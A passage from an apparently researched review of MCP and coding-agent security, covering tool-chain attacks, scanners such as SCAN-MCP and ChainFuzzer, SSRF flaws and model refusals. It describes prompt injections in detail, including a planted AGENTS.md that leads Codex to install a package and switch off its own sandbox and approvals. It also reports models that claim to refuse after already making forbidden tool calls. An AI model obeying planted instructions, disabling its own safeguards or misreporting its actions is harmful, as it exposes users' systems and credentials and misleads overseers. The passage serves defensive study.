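If coding agents could write reliable fixes, maintainers could clear their backlogs much faster. Ma and colleagues tested whether they can, using their dataset LiLCVE, which includes the 41 flaws mentioned above. They paired five repair agents with four models and gave each of the 20 combinations a description of the flaw without the real fix. A patch counted as successful only if it stopped the original attack and several variations without breaking the software's normal functions.

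The average success rate was 25.8 percent, compared with 36.6 percent for 75 flaws in similar software that didn't depend on a model's actions. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41. Adding up the attempts by all 20 combinations shows large differences between types of flaw:

| What the application does with the model's output | Flaws | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
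| Runs it as code or as an expression | 20 | 135 of 400 (34%) |
| Runs it as a database query | 7 | 16 of 132 (12%) |
| Lets it choose a tool or fill in the arguments | 7 | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Displays it, for example as part of a web page | 4 | 5 of 64 (8%) |
| Interprets it as a structured message | 3 | 33 of 60 (55%) |

The third row is closest to the flaws in preset tools, and no combination repaired more than two of its seven flaws. Ma and colleagues think code execution is easier to repair because the dangerous line, such as a call to `eval`, is easy to find. A flaw in how a model chooses tools may have no such line, and the repair has to block harmful choices without blocking useful ones.

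Of the failed attempts, 469 produced a patch, and 339 of those patches (72.3 percent) passed only one of the two kinds of test. Of these, 120 stopped the attacks but broke a normal function, and 219 kept the software working but left it exploitable. The second group is more dangerous because a maintainer who runs only the functional tests will see nothing wrong. More than half of the patches that passed the functional tests left the flaw open.

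One failed patch was for LlamaIndex, a framework that let a model write database queries. An attacker could use a database command to create files on the server. The agent's patch rejected any query containing that command's name, which also blocked harmless queries that used the same word. LlamaIndex's developers instead configured the database to block the action, however the query was worded.

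Newer models will probably do better. GPT-4o averaged 10 percent across the five agents, while GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 36 percent. But a maintainer would still need security tests that include variations on the original attack, and many small projects have no such tests.

### How two tools can do what neither allows alone

Even perfect repairs would leave the problem of combinations. Zha and colleagues describe a server with two tools. `write_file` saves text to a file, and `execute_command` runs shell commands but rejects any that contain a forbidden word, such as the name of the command that deletes files. An attacker who steers the agent can get past the restriction in two calls:

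1. The agent uses `write_file` to save a script that contains the forbidden command. The tool allows this because it only saves text.
2. The agent uses `execute_command` to run the script. The tool allows this too, because it checks the command and not the contents of the file.

The problem does not depend on the word filter, though the filter is weak protection. The coding agent with one tool for editing files and another for running tests has the same problem, even though both of its handlers work as intended.

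*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes the problem mathematically. Let A be the set of things an agent can do. A rule S → T means an agent with every ability in S gains the abilities in T. The closure of A, written cl(A), contains A and every ability the agent can gain through repeated use of the rules. The agent is safe if cl(A) doesn't contain a forbidden ability f, such as running an attacker's code.

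With the single rule {write, run} → {f}, the closures are:

- cl({write}) = {write}
- cl({run}) = {run}
- cl({write, run}) = {write, run, f}

Two tools can each be safe alone but unsafe together, so checking them separately can't prove that the pair is safe. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

Adding an ability can expand the closure but never shrink it, so a security review of a set of tools is out of date as soon as someone adds another. A computer can calculate the closure quickly if someone has already written down the rules, but in practice it's hard to know what the rules are.

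### The official git server and the file server

Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* describes how two separate servers could be combined to run code. The official MCP server for git could turn any folder into a git repository. Each repository has a settings file that can make git run a program whenever it processes certain files. The git server had no tool for editing those settings, but many users also had a tool that could write files, such as the official Filesystem server.

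An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent create a repository with the git server, change the repository's settings with the file-writing tool, and then add a file with git. Adding the file would make git run the attacker's program.

Cyata, a security company, first reported the git server's missing path checks in June 2025, before it had found a way to run code. Anthropic marked the report as informative the next day, reopened it in July after Cyata demonstrated code execution, and released a fix in December. The Hacker News (2026) gives one of the flaws, the failure to keep the server inside its permitted repository, a severity score of 7.1 out of 10. That is below the threshold for critical, but the score covers that flaw alone, not the chain of flaws.

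The fixed version checks that git stays inside the permitted repository, but the git server can't control what another server writes there. A user who runs both servers should also stop the file-writing tool from changing git's settings. Cyata recommends checking which servers run together.

### SCAN-MCP's search for chains

To find out how often such combinations occur, Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP, which they described in November 2026. It examines all the tools on a server together:

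1. It finds the handler behind each tool and extracts the code that the handler uses.
2. A language model identifies where outside data enters each tool and which dangerous operations the tool performs. For every ordered pair of tools, the model also judges whether the first could supply something the second uses, such as a file. SCAN-MCP then links the pairs into chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in a dangerous operation.
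3. The model outlines an attack for each problem and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file. SCAN-MCP counts this as a report, though nobody has yet tried the attack.

The researchers ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. They then tried to reproduce every report from a random sample of 100 servers.

| | Single tool | Chain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from all servers | 18,701 | 8,422 | 27,123 |
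| Reports from the sample | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Confirmed in the sample | 105 | 19 | 124 |

Running the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains without the earlier steps never produced the predicted effect. This is good evidence that reviewing only the final tool could have missed these problems.

Zha and colleagues warn that the 27,123 reports don't measure how common vulnerabilities are. In a sample of 20 chain reports, 19 were real, but that doesn't establish that 95 percent of all 8,422 are. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31 percent of all chain reports but none in the sample, so SCAN-MCP's accuracy on large servers is unknown. Many reports also overlap.

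The sample gives a better idea of how common chains are. Nine of the 100 servers had at least one confirmed chain, which suggests a true share of roughly 4 to 16 percent. That is probably an underestimate, because SCAN-MCP looks only for chains within one server and would miss the combination that Cyata found. It also filters out some real chains to avoid false alarms. When the researchers turned the filters off, they confirmed 27 chains instead of 19, but they had to check 96 reports.

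One confirmed chain involved a popular server that operates a web browser. The agent opens an attacker's page, clicks its button for choosing a file, and uploads a private file from the user's computer. The maintainers first said the problem was outside their security policy, but about two weeks later they fixed it by changing how the upload tool handles file paths. Fixing one tool can therefore break a chain, but someone has to notice the chain first, because uploading files is the tool's normal function.

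### ChainFuzzer's tests on working agents

SCAN-MCP's analysts called the tools themselves, so their results don't show that a language model would carry out the whole chain. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, tested this on 20 popular open-source agent applications, using GPT-5.1 as the model. Their system works backwards from the danger:

1. It finds tools whose input can reach a dangerous operation, then looks for other tools that could supply that input, either directly or through a file or database. A language model removes chains that no realistic task would need.
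2. It writes a request that should make the agent use those tools in order. If the agent does something else, ChainFuzzer compares the agent's actions with the intended chain and revises the request. It accepts a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row.
3. It adds harmful input, either in the user's message or in outside content such as a web page, and checks whether that input reaches the dangerous operation. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer tries other versions.

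The 20 applications had 998 tools. ChainFuzzer found 2,388 possible chains, got the agents to follow 2,213 of them reliably, and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications. Of those vulnerabilities, 302 needed more than one tool. When the researchers turned off the search for chains, ChainFuzzer found only 63.

Fixing the 302 vulnerabilities may not take 302 separate repairs. ChainFuzzer identified only 199 tools that could perform a dangerous operation, and every vulnerability is a chain of tools that ends in one of them. Many chains must share a final tool, so restricting that tool could break several chains at once. Some of the final tools are probably meant to run code. In the paper's main example, an agent searches for a software patch, downloads it, saves it and runs it, which may be what the user asked for.

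The risk also depends on who supplies the harmful input. In 225 of the 365 cases, it came from the user. That is a serious risk for a company whose agent serves the public, but a much smaller one for somebody running an agent on their own computer. In the other 140 cases, the harmful input came from outside content, which threatens both.

### What a review of one tool can guarantee

Reviewing one tool can establish a firm limit on what that tool does. For example, `write_report`, the short handler that checks a report's name before saving it, can only save text files in the reports folder, whatever other tools the agent has. But the review can't establish that those files are harmless, because another tool might run them or treat them as instructions.

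Reviewers could record what each tool can read, change, start and send. Whoever assembles the agent could then compare these records, looking for pairs in which one tool can change something the other runs, or one reads private data and the other sends data out. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a database tool followed by an email tool. Each can comply with its own security policy while the agent emails confidential records to a stranger.

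Ten tools make 90 ordered pairs, which a person could check in an afternoon. Fifty tools make 2,450, so a large set needs software such as SCAN-MCP. For an agent that can only search notes and save reports, reviewing each tool and quickly comparing them may well be enough.

The developer of a single MCP server can't make this comparison because they don't know what else the user will install. Rules for the whole set have to come from the host application, or from a proxy that sees every call. Researchers have proposed several kinds:

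- **Fixed plans.** The agent decides which tools it will need before it starts, and the system restricts later calls to that plan. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes IPIGuard as working this way.
- **Separate instructions and data.** CaMeL works out the steps from the user's request alone, so text that the agent reads later can't change them. It also labels data to restrict where the agent can send it, as *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) explains.
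- **Permissions that follow the data.** In *ChainCaps* (2026), each piece of data carries a list of permitted uses, and combining data can't create a permission that none of the pieces had. If text from a web page has no permission to run as a command, saving it to a file doesn't give it one.

These rules address the combination directly, but they have gaps. ChainCaps can only follow data that passes through its proxy, so it may miss what happens inside a running script. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), which proposes another system for controlling data, notes that someone has to write the labels and that a harmful request, such as a command to delete something, may carry no data. The evidence can also be limited. For instance, *ToolGuardian* (2026) tested its security rules on just 16 tools and 20 scenarios.

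Rules about data work better for an email assistant than for a coding agent. The host can forbid an email assistant to send private messages to any address the user didn't provide, and most users will rarely notice. But once a coding agent has read a stranger's bug report, that text may have influenced all the code it writes afterwards. A strict rule would stop the agent from running its own code, including the tests for the bug it was asked to fix. A looser rule might let the attack through, so the tests should still run in a sandbox.

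## Whether the model refuses or alters a harmful call

An attacker who works through an agent needs the model to make the harmful call. If the model refuses, or changes the argument to something harmless, the attack fails even when the handler is unsafe or the tool accepts any shell command. Models do refuse and alter harmful calls, but there is disagreement about how far developers can rely on this.

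### Arguments that the agent cleans up

Sun and colleagues' system VIPER-MCP finds flaws in MCP servers and tries to exploit them. During these attempts, agents often altered the attacker's suspicious values before sending them, by escaping quotation marks, removing semicolons or substituting an ordinary file name.

This happened with lanhu-mcp, the server that builds a file path from a project ID in a web address. When the attack put directory names in place of the ID, the agent replaced them with a number. VIPER-MCP needed five rounds to get a visible result. Another server, context-sync, has a `git` tool that inserts a file path into a shell command. The agent kept escaping the punctuation that the attack depended on, and the attack took eight rounds. Each round used four prompts, so the two attacks needed about 20 and 32 prompts.

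Some of this rewriting comes from safety training, according to the paper. In the context-sync case, though, the agent seems to have changed the text because it looked like a malformed file name. Correcting a file name is a weak safeguard because the model isn't judging whether the call is dangerous.

Both of those attacks eventually succeeded, so they can't show how often rewriting stops an attack for good. The test on 130 servers with known flaws is more informative. VIPER-MCP exploited 120 of them with GPT-5.4 in every role, including the agent under attack. The paper attributes the ten misses to types of flaws that VIPER-MCP doesn't look for. If that's right, GPT-5.4's caution didn't protect any server with a flaw that VIPER-MCP does look for, including servers whose flaws other people had found.

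VIPER-MCP exploited far more servers when it favoured developing the prompts that had come closest to working than when it chose prompts at random, which exploited only 77. It could also monitor the server from the inside, which a stranger who hides text in a web page can't do. But much of this software is open source, so an attacker could practise on a private copy first. An attack prepared that way might not work as reliably on somebody else's agent.

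Rewriting can also hide a flaw from developers. A developer might try one hostile prompt, see a harmless argument arrive and conclude that the handler is safe, but the handler would still be vulnerable to any caller that doesn't rewrite its arguments.

### Writing an attack and carrying it out

VIPER-MCP uses language models in two roles. One model writes the attack prompts, decides how to change them and judges the results. Another acts as the victim's agent, which reads the prompts and calls the tools. Sun and colleagues tried five models in each role. The table shows how many of the 130 servers each pairing exploited.

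| Model acting as the agent | Attacks by GPT-5.4-mini | Attacks by Llama-3.3-70B | Attacks by GLM-4-32B | Attacks by Qwen3-235B | Attacks by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84 | 70 | 71 | 20 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86 | 80 | 74 | 29 | 0 |
| GLM-4-32B | 86 | 77 | 72 | 26 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83 | 72 | 73 | 22 | 1 |

The results in the last column came from Claude Haiku 4.5 refusing to write attacks, so they don't show that Claude protects the servers it is connected to. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the agent, Claude made harmful calls on 83 servers, compared with 84 to 88 for the other four models. A model's refusal to write attacks does little to protect the user of an agent, because the attacker can choose a different model to write them.

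Changing the agent while keeping the same attacker never changed the result by more than ten servers, so none of the five models was much safer than the others as the agent. Comparisons between columns are less reliable, because the model that wrote the attacks also judged whether they had worked.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, and larger ones may refuse more. On the ticket website described earlier, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attack. But that test repeated a fixed set of attacks, which are easier to resist than prompts an attacker rewrites after each failure.

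### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

*Takedown* (2025) described attacks on eight coding agents. In October 2026, Forever Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that it had stopped a coding agent from installing a malicious JavaScript package on a customer's computer. The agent was following instructions in a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder.

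Developers use AGENTS.md files to give coding agents instructions about a project, such as how to run its tests. The company reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex:

1. A web page saves the file to the Downloads folder. The user doesn't have to click anything.
2. The user opens Codex in that folder and gives it any task. Codex reads the file first, provided that it trusts the folder, which it does once the user has worked there.
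3. Codex follows the file and changes its own settings, adding a new tool server for Codex to start.
4. The command behind that entry installs the attacker's package.

Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90 percent of attempts, according to *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026). In most of these tests, the researchers replaced the package with a harmless program that opened a calculator. They ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine.

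Codex refuses some requests of this kind. Markovic reports that it refuses a short request to install a package, but it followed a planted 13-kilobyte file that looked like routine engineering guidelines. Both requested the same action, so the refusal must have depended on how the request looked.

The new settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions run the attacker's command in any folder. The security engineer Marc David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the file also told Codex to start a second session without approval requests or a sandbox. A model that follows such instructions can therefore switch off the defences meant to contain it, unless something outside the model prevents that. This supports NVIDIA's advice to stop agents from editing their own configuration.

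The researchers also wrote a file for Anthropic's Claude Code. It asked the agent to change a setting so that its requests, which carry the user's login token, went to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code did this about half the time. The researchers found it much harder to fool than Codex, but the two percentages don't measure that difference, because the attack on Codex ran code instead of stealing a token.

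Both figures also assume that the file is already in place and that the user opens an agent in that folder. Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, though its customers may not be typical. The company never found out how the file reached the customer's computer. The company itself demonstrated the route through a web page.

### Commands that Claude refused

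Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) reports a much better result for the model. A researcher took over the connection between Claude Desktop and its Chrome extension, so everything Claude read in the browser came from the researcher. In one test the user had four tabs open, and Claude reported only two tabs, both invented by the researcher.

The researcher then tried to get Claude to run commands. The fake pages appeared to come from trusted sites, and one presented a terminal command as a fix for a programming problem. Claude refused every time, even as the researcher refined the text over 14 versions. It detected instructions hidden from human readers, orders addressed to AI agents, and writing that didn't fit the supposed source. Sometimes it checked a claim with a web search.

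Even with no successes across 14 versions, treated as independent attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 19 percent. The attack also required a program already running on the victim's computer, and an attacker with that much access would gain little from having Claude run a command. The refusals still give some evidence of how Claude treats hostile text, but Claude believed the fake pages and repeated false information in its summaries. Preamble itself warns against relying on the model as the only defence.

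Claude refused all of these commands but followed the planted file half the time, most likely because of where the instructions appeared. An instruction file is meant to give an AI agent orders, so orders there look less suspicious than orders on a web page. In Anthropic's internal exercise, Claude nearly always obeyed a harmful instruction that the user had pasted in, which supports this explanation. But the products and the requested actions also differed, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

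### Refusing in words while making the call

A model that clearly refuses a request may still call the tool. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated preset tools for work in six fields, including finance and server maintenance. They made requests that broke the rules of the job, mostly using a jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's safety training). They counted a forbidden call even if another program then blocked it.

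They also varied the system prompt, telling the model either to check that each action was authorised (the cautious version) or to call tools before answering (the eager version). The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model made no forbidden call.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt | Eager prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
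| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

With the eager prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 final answers, but it had already made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79.3 percent). The figure for Claude was 7.2 percent. The cautious prompt made refusing after a forbidden call less common for most models, but it still happened in 219 runs, or about 5 percent.

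The 79.3 percent figure may be less serious than it sounds. The eager prompt told the model to gather information before responding, so a model that looked up a record and then declined to reveal it was partly following that instruction. By the study's definition, none of those final answers contained the planted personal data. A late refusal can therefore still keep data from the person asking, but it can't undo a command that has deleted files or installed a program. This makes the finding more important for tools that change things than for tools that only read.

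Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to its using tools less often. With the ordinary prompt, Claude called no tools in 74 percent of runs. Among runs where a model called at least one tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time. This second comparison seems a little unfair to Claude, because it leaves out the runs with no tool calls, and calling no tools is a sensible response to a forbidden request. Avoiding tools would be a fault only if Claude also did so when the request was legitimate.

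Claude's failures are more worrying. In one run it recognised the jailbreak, resolved to follow security policy, and then tried to read four passwords and keys for live systems. It reasoned that the tools' own access controls would decide whether the user had permission. By a rough keyword count, Claude acknowledged the risk and went ahead in 222 of its 254 failures.

The access controls blocked Claude in that run, but real tools may not have any. Sun and colleagues observe that MCP servers in practice leave it to the agent to construct safe arguments. Arguments go unchecked if the model and the handler's author each rely on the other to check them.

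The study also tested a program outside the model that blocks forbidden calls. The models attempted about as many of these calls with the program as without it, but with the ordinary prompt, the share of runs that revealed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. Like a command checker, the program can block a call even when the model doesn't recognise the attack.

### Shell commands and preset calls under the same attack

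None of these tests compares free-form and preset calls under the same attack. Sun and colleagues excluded tools designed to run commands, and Cartagena and Teixeira gave their models only preset tools. Forever Security attacked coding agents, which can run commands, but didn't try the same attack on an agent limited to preset tools. In Preamble's test, the hostile text came through preset browser tools and the attack's goal was to get the model to run a shell command, so the two kinds of tool had different roles. Preamble doesn't name the version of Claude it tested, and the rates for Codex and Claude Code are for products whose underlying models change.

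It is unclear whether a model would refuse or alter more harmful calls when it writes free-form commands or when it uses preset tools. A model can recognise a shell command that deletes files because it can see the whole command. It can't see that a handler will paste a file name into a shell, so it may be less likely to refuse the equivalent preset call. But a semicolon is normal in a shell command and odd in a file name, so the model is more likely to remove it from the preset call.

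To find out, researchers could give one model the same planted text and the same harmless goal, such as creating an empty file, and count how often the attack succeeded with each kind of tool. They would need to let the attacker revise the prompt, since a model that refuses the first version may comply with the thirtieth. Until such tests are done, the fact that a model usually refuses is not a good reason for a developer to leave checks out of a handler or loosen a shell's sandbox.

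## Preset tools that fetch web addresses and server-side request forgery

A tool that fetches web pages doesn't need a shell, but whoever chooses its argument decides where the server sends a request. If the handler will contact any address, an attacker can use it for server-side request forgery (SSRF).

Suppose a company runs a support assistant on a cloud machine and gives it a preset tool, `fetch_page`, for opening links that customers send. An attack could go like this:

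1. The attacker submits a support ticket that asks the assistant to open a link. The link leads to an administration page on the company's internal network.
2. The model calls `fetch_page` with that address. The address is a valid string, so the call passes the schema.
3. The handler requests the page from the company's own machine. The internal page accepts the request because it comes from inside the network.
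4. The handler returns the page to the model, which may quote it in its answer to the ticket.

An attacker who can call a remote MCP server directly doesn't need the ticket or the model. In the pattern the security company Bishop Fox describes, the server sends the response back to the caller. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page has a harder job, because the response goes into someone else's conversation. They could tell the model to make a second fetch to their own website, with the stolen text in the address.

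The argument can be just part of an address. Some tools take a path, which the handler adds to a base address the developer chose. Others take the base address itself, called an endpoint. For example, a server for searching CKAN open-data portals had a `base_url` argument so that one tool could search many portals. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33060* (2026), the tool would send requests to any address given in that argument.

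### What the server can reach

A company's firewall usually blocks outside connections to its internal systems but lets the company's own machines connect to each other. An MCP server on one of those machines can therefore reach private websites and databases. It can also reach loopback services, which accept connections only from programs on the same machine and so often have no password. On a cloud machine, it may be able to reach the metadata service and the credentials it provides.

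GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) describes all three risks in auth-fetch-mcp, a server with one tool for fetching pages and another for downloading media. The page-fetching tool could return cloud credentials in its response, and the download tool could save them to disk.

A local MCP server isn't necessarily safer, because the user's laptop may be connected to the office network.

The damage also depends on how much of the request the attacker controls. Grafana, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, has an MCP server that lets callers name a Grafana site in a header (an extra field sent with a request). In July 2026, Grafana (2026) disclosed that a stranger could put another address there and receive the server's own access token. After the fix, the server no longer sent its token to other addresses, but it still sent requests to them. In August, Grafana (2026) disclosed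 a second flaw, with a severity score of 9.1, that let callers of one tool choose a request's destination, method (whether it reads or changes something), path and body, and read the response.

Control over the method matters because Amazon's newer metadata service requires a session token before it returns credentials, and getting the token takes a request with a particular method. An attacker who controls only the address can't make that request. In *Valid but never issued session spoofing and SSRF in Grafana MCP*, Pillar Security's researchers made both requests through Grafana's tool and retrieved dummy credentials from a test service. They note that not every Grafana MCP server can reach a metadata service.

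SSRF can also leak credentials to the public internet. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) describes a tool in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases that fetched the next page of a set of health records. The tool attached its access token to every request, so an attacker who supplied their own website's address would receive the token. Blocking requests to internal addresses wouldn't prevent this.

### Why checking the text of an address isn't enough

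A developer might try to protect `fetch_page` like this:

```python
def fetch_page(url):
    host = urlparse(url).hostname
    if host in BLOCKED_HOSTS:
        raise ValueError("address not allowed")
    return requests.get(url).text
```

The check looks only at the host name, but fetching a page takes several steps:

1. The software takes the host name from the address.
2. It asks the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, for the matching IP address, which is the number that identifies a machine on the network.
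3. It connects to that IP address and sends the request.
4. The other machine returns either a page or a redirect, which tells the software to try another address. By default, `requests.get` follows redirects, starting again from step 1.

Anyone who owns a domain can make its name resolve to any IP address, including an internal one, so a check that looks only at the name can be bypassed. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026), the search server mcp-searxng compared the host name with a list of forbidden names and addresses but never looked up which IP address the name resolved to. The CKAN server's first fix had the same flaw, which led to a second report, OSV's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026), five months after the first.

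The defence is to look up the hostname and check the resulting IP address. Accepting only public addresses is safer than blocking a list of private ones. The FastMCP framework has a function that does this and also rejects IPv6 addresses that contain a blocked IPv4 address. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises developers not to write this check themselves, because attackers can write IP addresses in unusual notations that homemade code often misses.

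A correct check can be out of date by the time the handler connects. Suppose the handler looks up the attacker's domain, gets a public IP address and approves it. `requests.get` then looks up the name again, and this time the attacker's DNS server returns an internal address. This is called *DNS rebinding*. To prevent it, the handler should look up the name once and connect to the IP address it checked, which is called pinning. For example, in source code published on docs.rs, a Rust documentation site, the checking function returns the approved IP addresses so that the connecting code can use them without another lookup.

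Redirects can also get around a check on the first address. The attacker gives the tool a link to an ordinary public page, and that page redirects it to an internal service. Syed Anas Mohiuddin's *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026), a draft by an independent researcher, recommends that servers not follow redirects by default. If a tool needs to follow them, its handler should check every new address as carefully as the first.

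All of these defences depend on the handler's code, so developers should also use firewall rules or a proxy to block connections to internal addresses, in case the handler approves one by mistake. mcp-fetch-server shows why this is useful. In December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) reported an SSRF flaw in two of its functions, `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`. Their names suggest that the developer had tried to check both the web address and the IP address behind it. The flaw still scored 9.2, though OffSeq knew of no attacks that used it. Version 1.2.0 fixes it.

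Where possible, a developer should also limit the tool to the sites it needs. This would stop an attacker from sending stolen data to most public websites, which a ban on internal addresses doesn't do. It also suits a tool that has to reach one internal site, such as a company wiki, since the developer can permit only that site. A general web-browsing tool can't work this way because its users may ask for any site.

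### The cases published in October 2026

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws Mohiuddin reported in their MCP servers: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin also said that five US federal MCP servers still had unresolved problems.

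Google's flaw, CVE-2026-14540, was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which also includes a general tool for sending web requests. Stanciuc reports that GitHub's advisory, GHSA-3x3x-8ffg-ghcv, attributes the flaw to the toolbox following redirects without restriction and not checking the IP address it was contacting. The toolbox did some basic cleaning of its input, according to MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026). But an attacker could supply a path that led to a redirect on the approved site, and the toolbox would follow it to an internal service or an outside address.

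The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google's fix added protection against DNS rebinding, along with lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges.

Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) lists that score but no independent one. The 8.0 includes a reduction because nobody had reported an exploit, so it isn't directly comparable with the base scores that most advisories give.

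In JPMorgan's case, a server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One accepted only addresses on approved domains, while the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. Mohiuddin says the bank confirmed the medium-severity flaw and deployed a fix.

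Weaviate's fix restricted the endpoint settings of its Google module to Google's own hosts. In DINUM's case, the official MCP server for France's open-data platform fetched addresses that other people had supplied.

The evidence is strongest for Google, which published its own record of the flaw and credited Mohiuddin. Stanciuc took the details of the JPMorgan and Weaviate fixes from Mohiuddin's account.

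### Mohiuddin's argument that the flaw is structural

In May 2026, Mohiuddin argued that SSRF in MCP servers was a structural problem, and therefore predicted that teams with different owners and no shared code would all produce it. After the five fixes, he wrote that his argument had "stopped being a guess".

His June draft suggests that the design might encourage the flaw because the host application relies on the server to limit what its tools can do, while the server is built to expect arguments that have already been vetted. Prompt injection can put an unvetted address in those arguments, and neither the host nor the server checks it.

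The alternative explanation is that developers are repeating a common mistake. SSRF is much older than MCP, and PortSwigger treats an MCP server as a web API with the usual web flaws. The mistake also occurs in AI software that doesn't use MCP. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, September 2026) reported an SSRF flaw in a kit for adding AI features to websites. Two of the kit's chat adapters accepted a file's address from the user's side, and the server fetched the file without checking the address.

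Both explanations predict that unrelated teams will make the same mistake, so the October cases don't show which is right. Mohiuddin was also looking for this flaw, and his five successes don't show how many servers handled addresses safely. A better test would compare MCP tools that fetch addresses with ordinary web APIs that do the same. If the MCP tools were vulnerable much more often, that would support his argument.

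The JPMorgan case favours the common mistake as the explanation, because the two tools were on the same server and used the same protocol, but only one lacked the check. ToolHive, a program that runs MCP servers in containers, had a similar inconsistency. According to OffSeq's *GHSA-pr64-jmmf-jp54*, it already had code for blocking private addresses but didn't use it when finding out how to log in to a remote server. That request came from outside the container, so the container didn't limit it. The flaw's severity score was only 4.7, and GitLab lists version 0.31.0 as the fix.

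Mohiuddin's draft also wrongly claims that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements. Model Context Protocol (2025) already required servers to validate all tool inputs, though that rule doesn't specify what validating an address involves. MCP's security guide explains this in a section about addresses that the client fetches while logging in to a server, so someone writing a fetch tool could easily miss the advice or assume it doesn't apply to them.

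A weaker version of the structural argument seems right. Developers often turn existing functions into MCP tools. A download function may have been safe when only the developer's code chose the address, but as a tool, it takes addresses from anyone who can influence the model. MCP can therefore make a missing address check dangerous in code that used to be safe, although it doesn't force the developer to leave the check out. Either explanation would justify including a safe fetching function in the kits that developers use to build MCP servers.

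*Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, describes scenarios in which an attacker enters through MCP and then exploits the trust between agents that communicate through a different protocol. The October cases don't test Mohiuddin's broader concern about such attacks, because SSRF in a single MCP server doesn't require the second step.

### When SSRF leads to code execution

Many SSRF flaws only let an attacker read data. The flaw in mcp-fetch-server, for instance, is rated as causing a serious loss of confidentiality but not letting an attacker change anything. Whether an attacker can do more than read data depends on how much of the request they control and what the internal service does with it.

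| What the attacker controls | What the internal service does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The address, without seeing the response | Responds at a different speed from an address that leads nowhere | The attacker learns that the service exists |
| The address, and sees the response | Returns data without asking for a login | The attacker reads the data |
| The address | Changes data in response to a simple fetch | The attacker changes or deletes records |
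| The address, method and body | Accepts new settings without asking for a login | The attacker changes the service's settings |
| The address, method and body | Runs jobs sent from inside the network | The attacker runs code on the service's machine |

Suppose a company's build server, which compiles and tests its software, accepts jobs from any machine on the internal network. With `fetch_page`, an attacker might be able to read the list of recent jobs. With a tool like Grafana's, which let callers choose the request's method and body, they might also submit a new job containing their own commands. Those commands would run on the build server, even though the flaw was in the MCP server.

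Restricting a tool to simple fetches helps, but some services change data or start jobs when they receive a fetch request. On the ticket website that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built, the assistant's fetch tool was enough to delete users.

An attacker can also use stolen cloud credentials to run code in the company's cloud account, if the credentials allow starting machines or changing the programs that run there. With credentials that only give access to one folder of files, the attacker can read those files but can't run code using the credentials alone. The permissions the company gave the MCP server's machine may therefore matter more than the SSRF flaw.

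An SSRF flaw can also be one part of a longer attack. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* describes a chain from SSRF to remote code execution in mcp-atlassian, a popular unofficial server for the workplace tools Jira and Confluence. The server accepted connections from other machines without authentication, so anyone on the same network could use the developer's laptop as a proxy into the corporate network or write a file anywhere on the laptop, including one that the laptop would later run. TROOPERS's *Breaking the Control Plane*, a summary of a conference talk, also lists control of outbound requests, control of files and full remote code execution among the results of attacks on an Atlassian server with over 4 million downloads.

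Companies can make these attacks harder by requiring a login for internal services, even for requests from inside the network. They can also give the MCP server's machine as few cloud permissions as possible. Neither measure would be enough for a server like mcp-atlassian, where the attacker could write files on the machine running it.

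## The dispute over command execution that MCP intends

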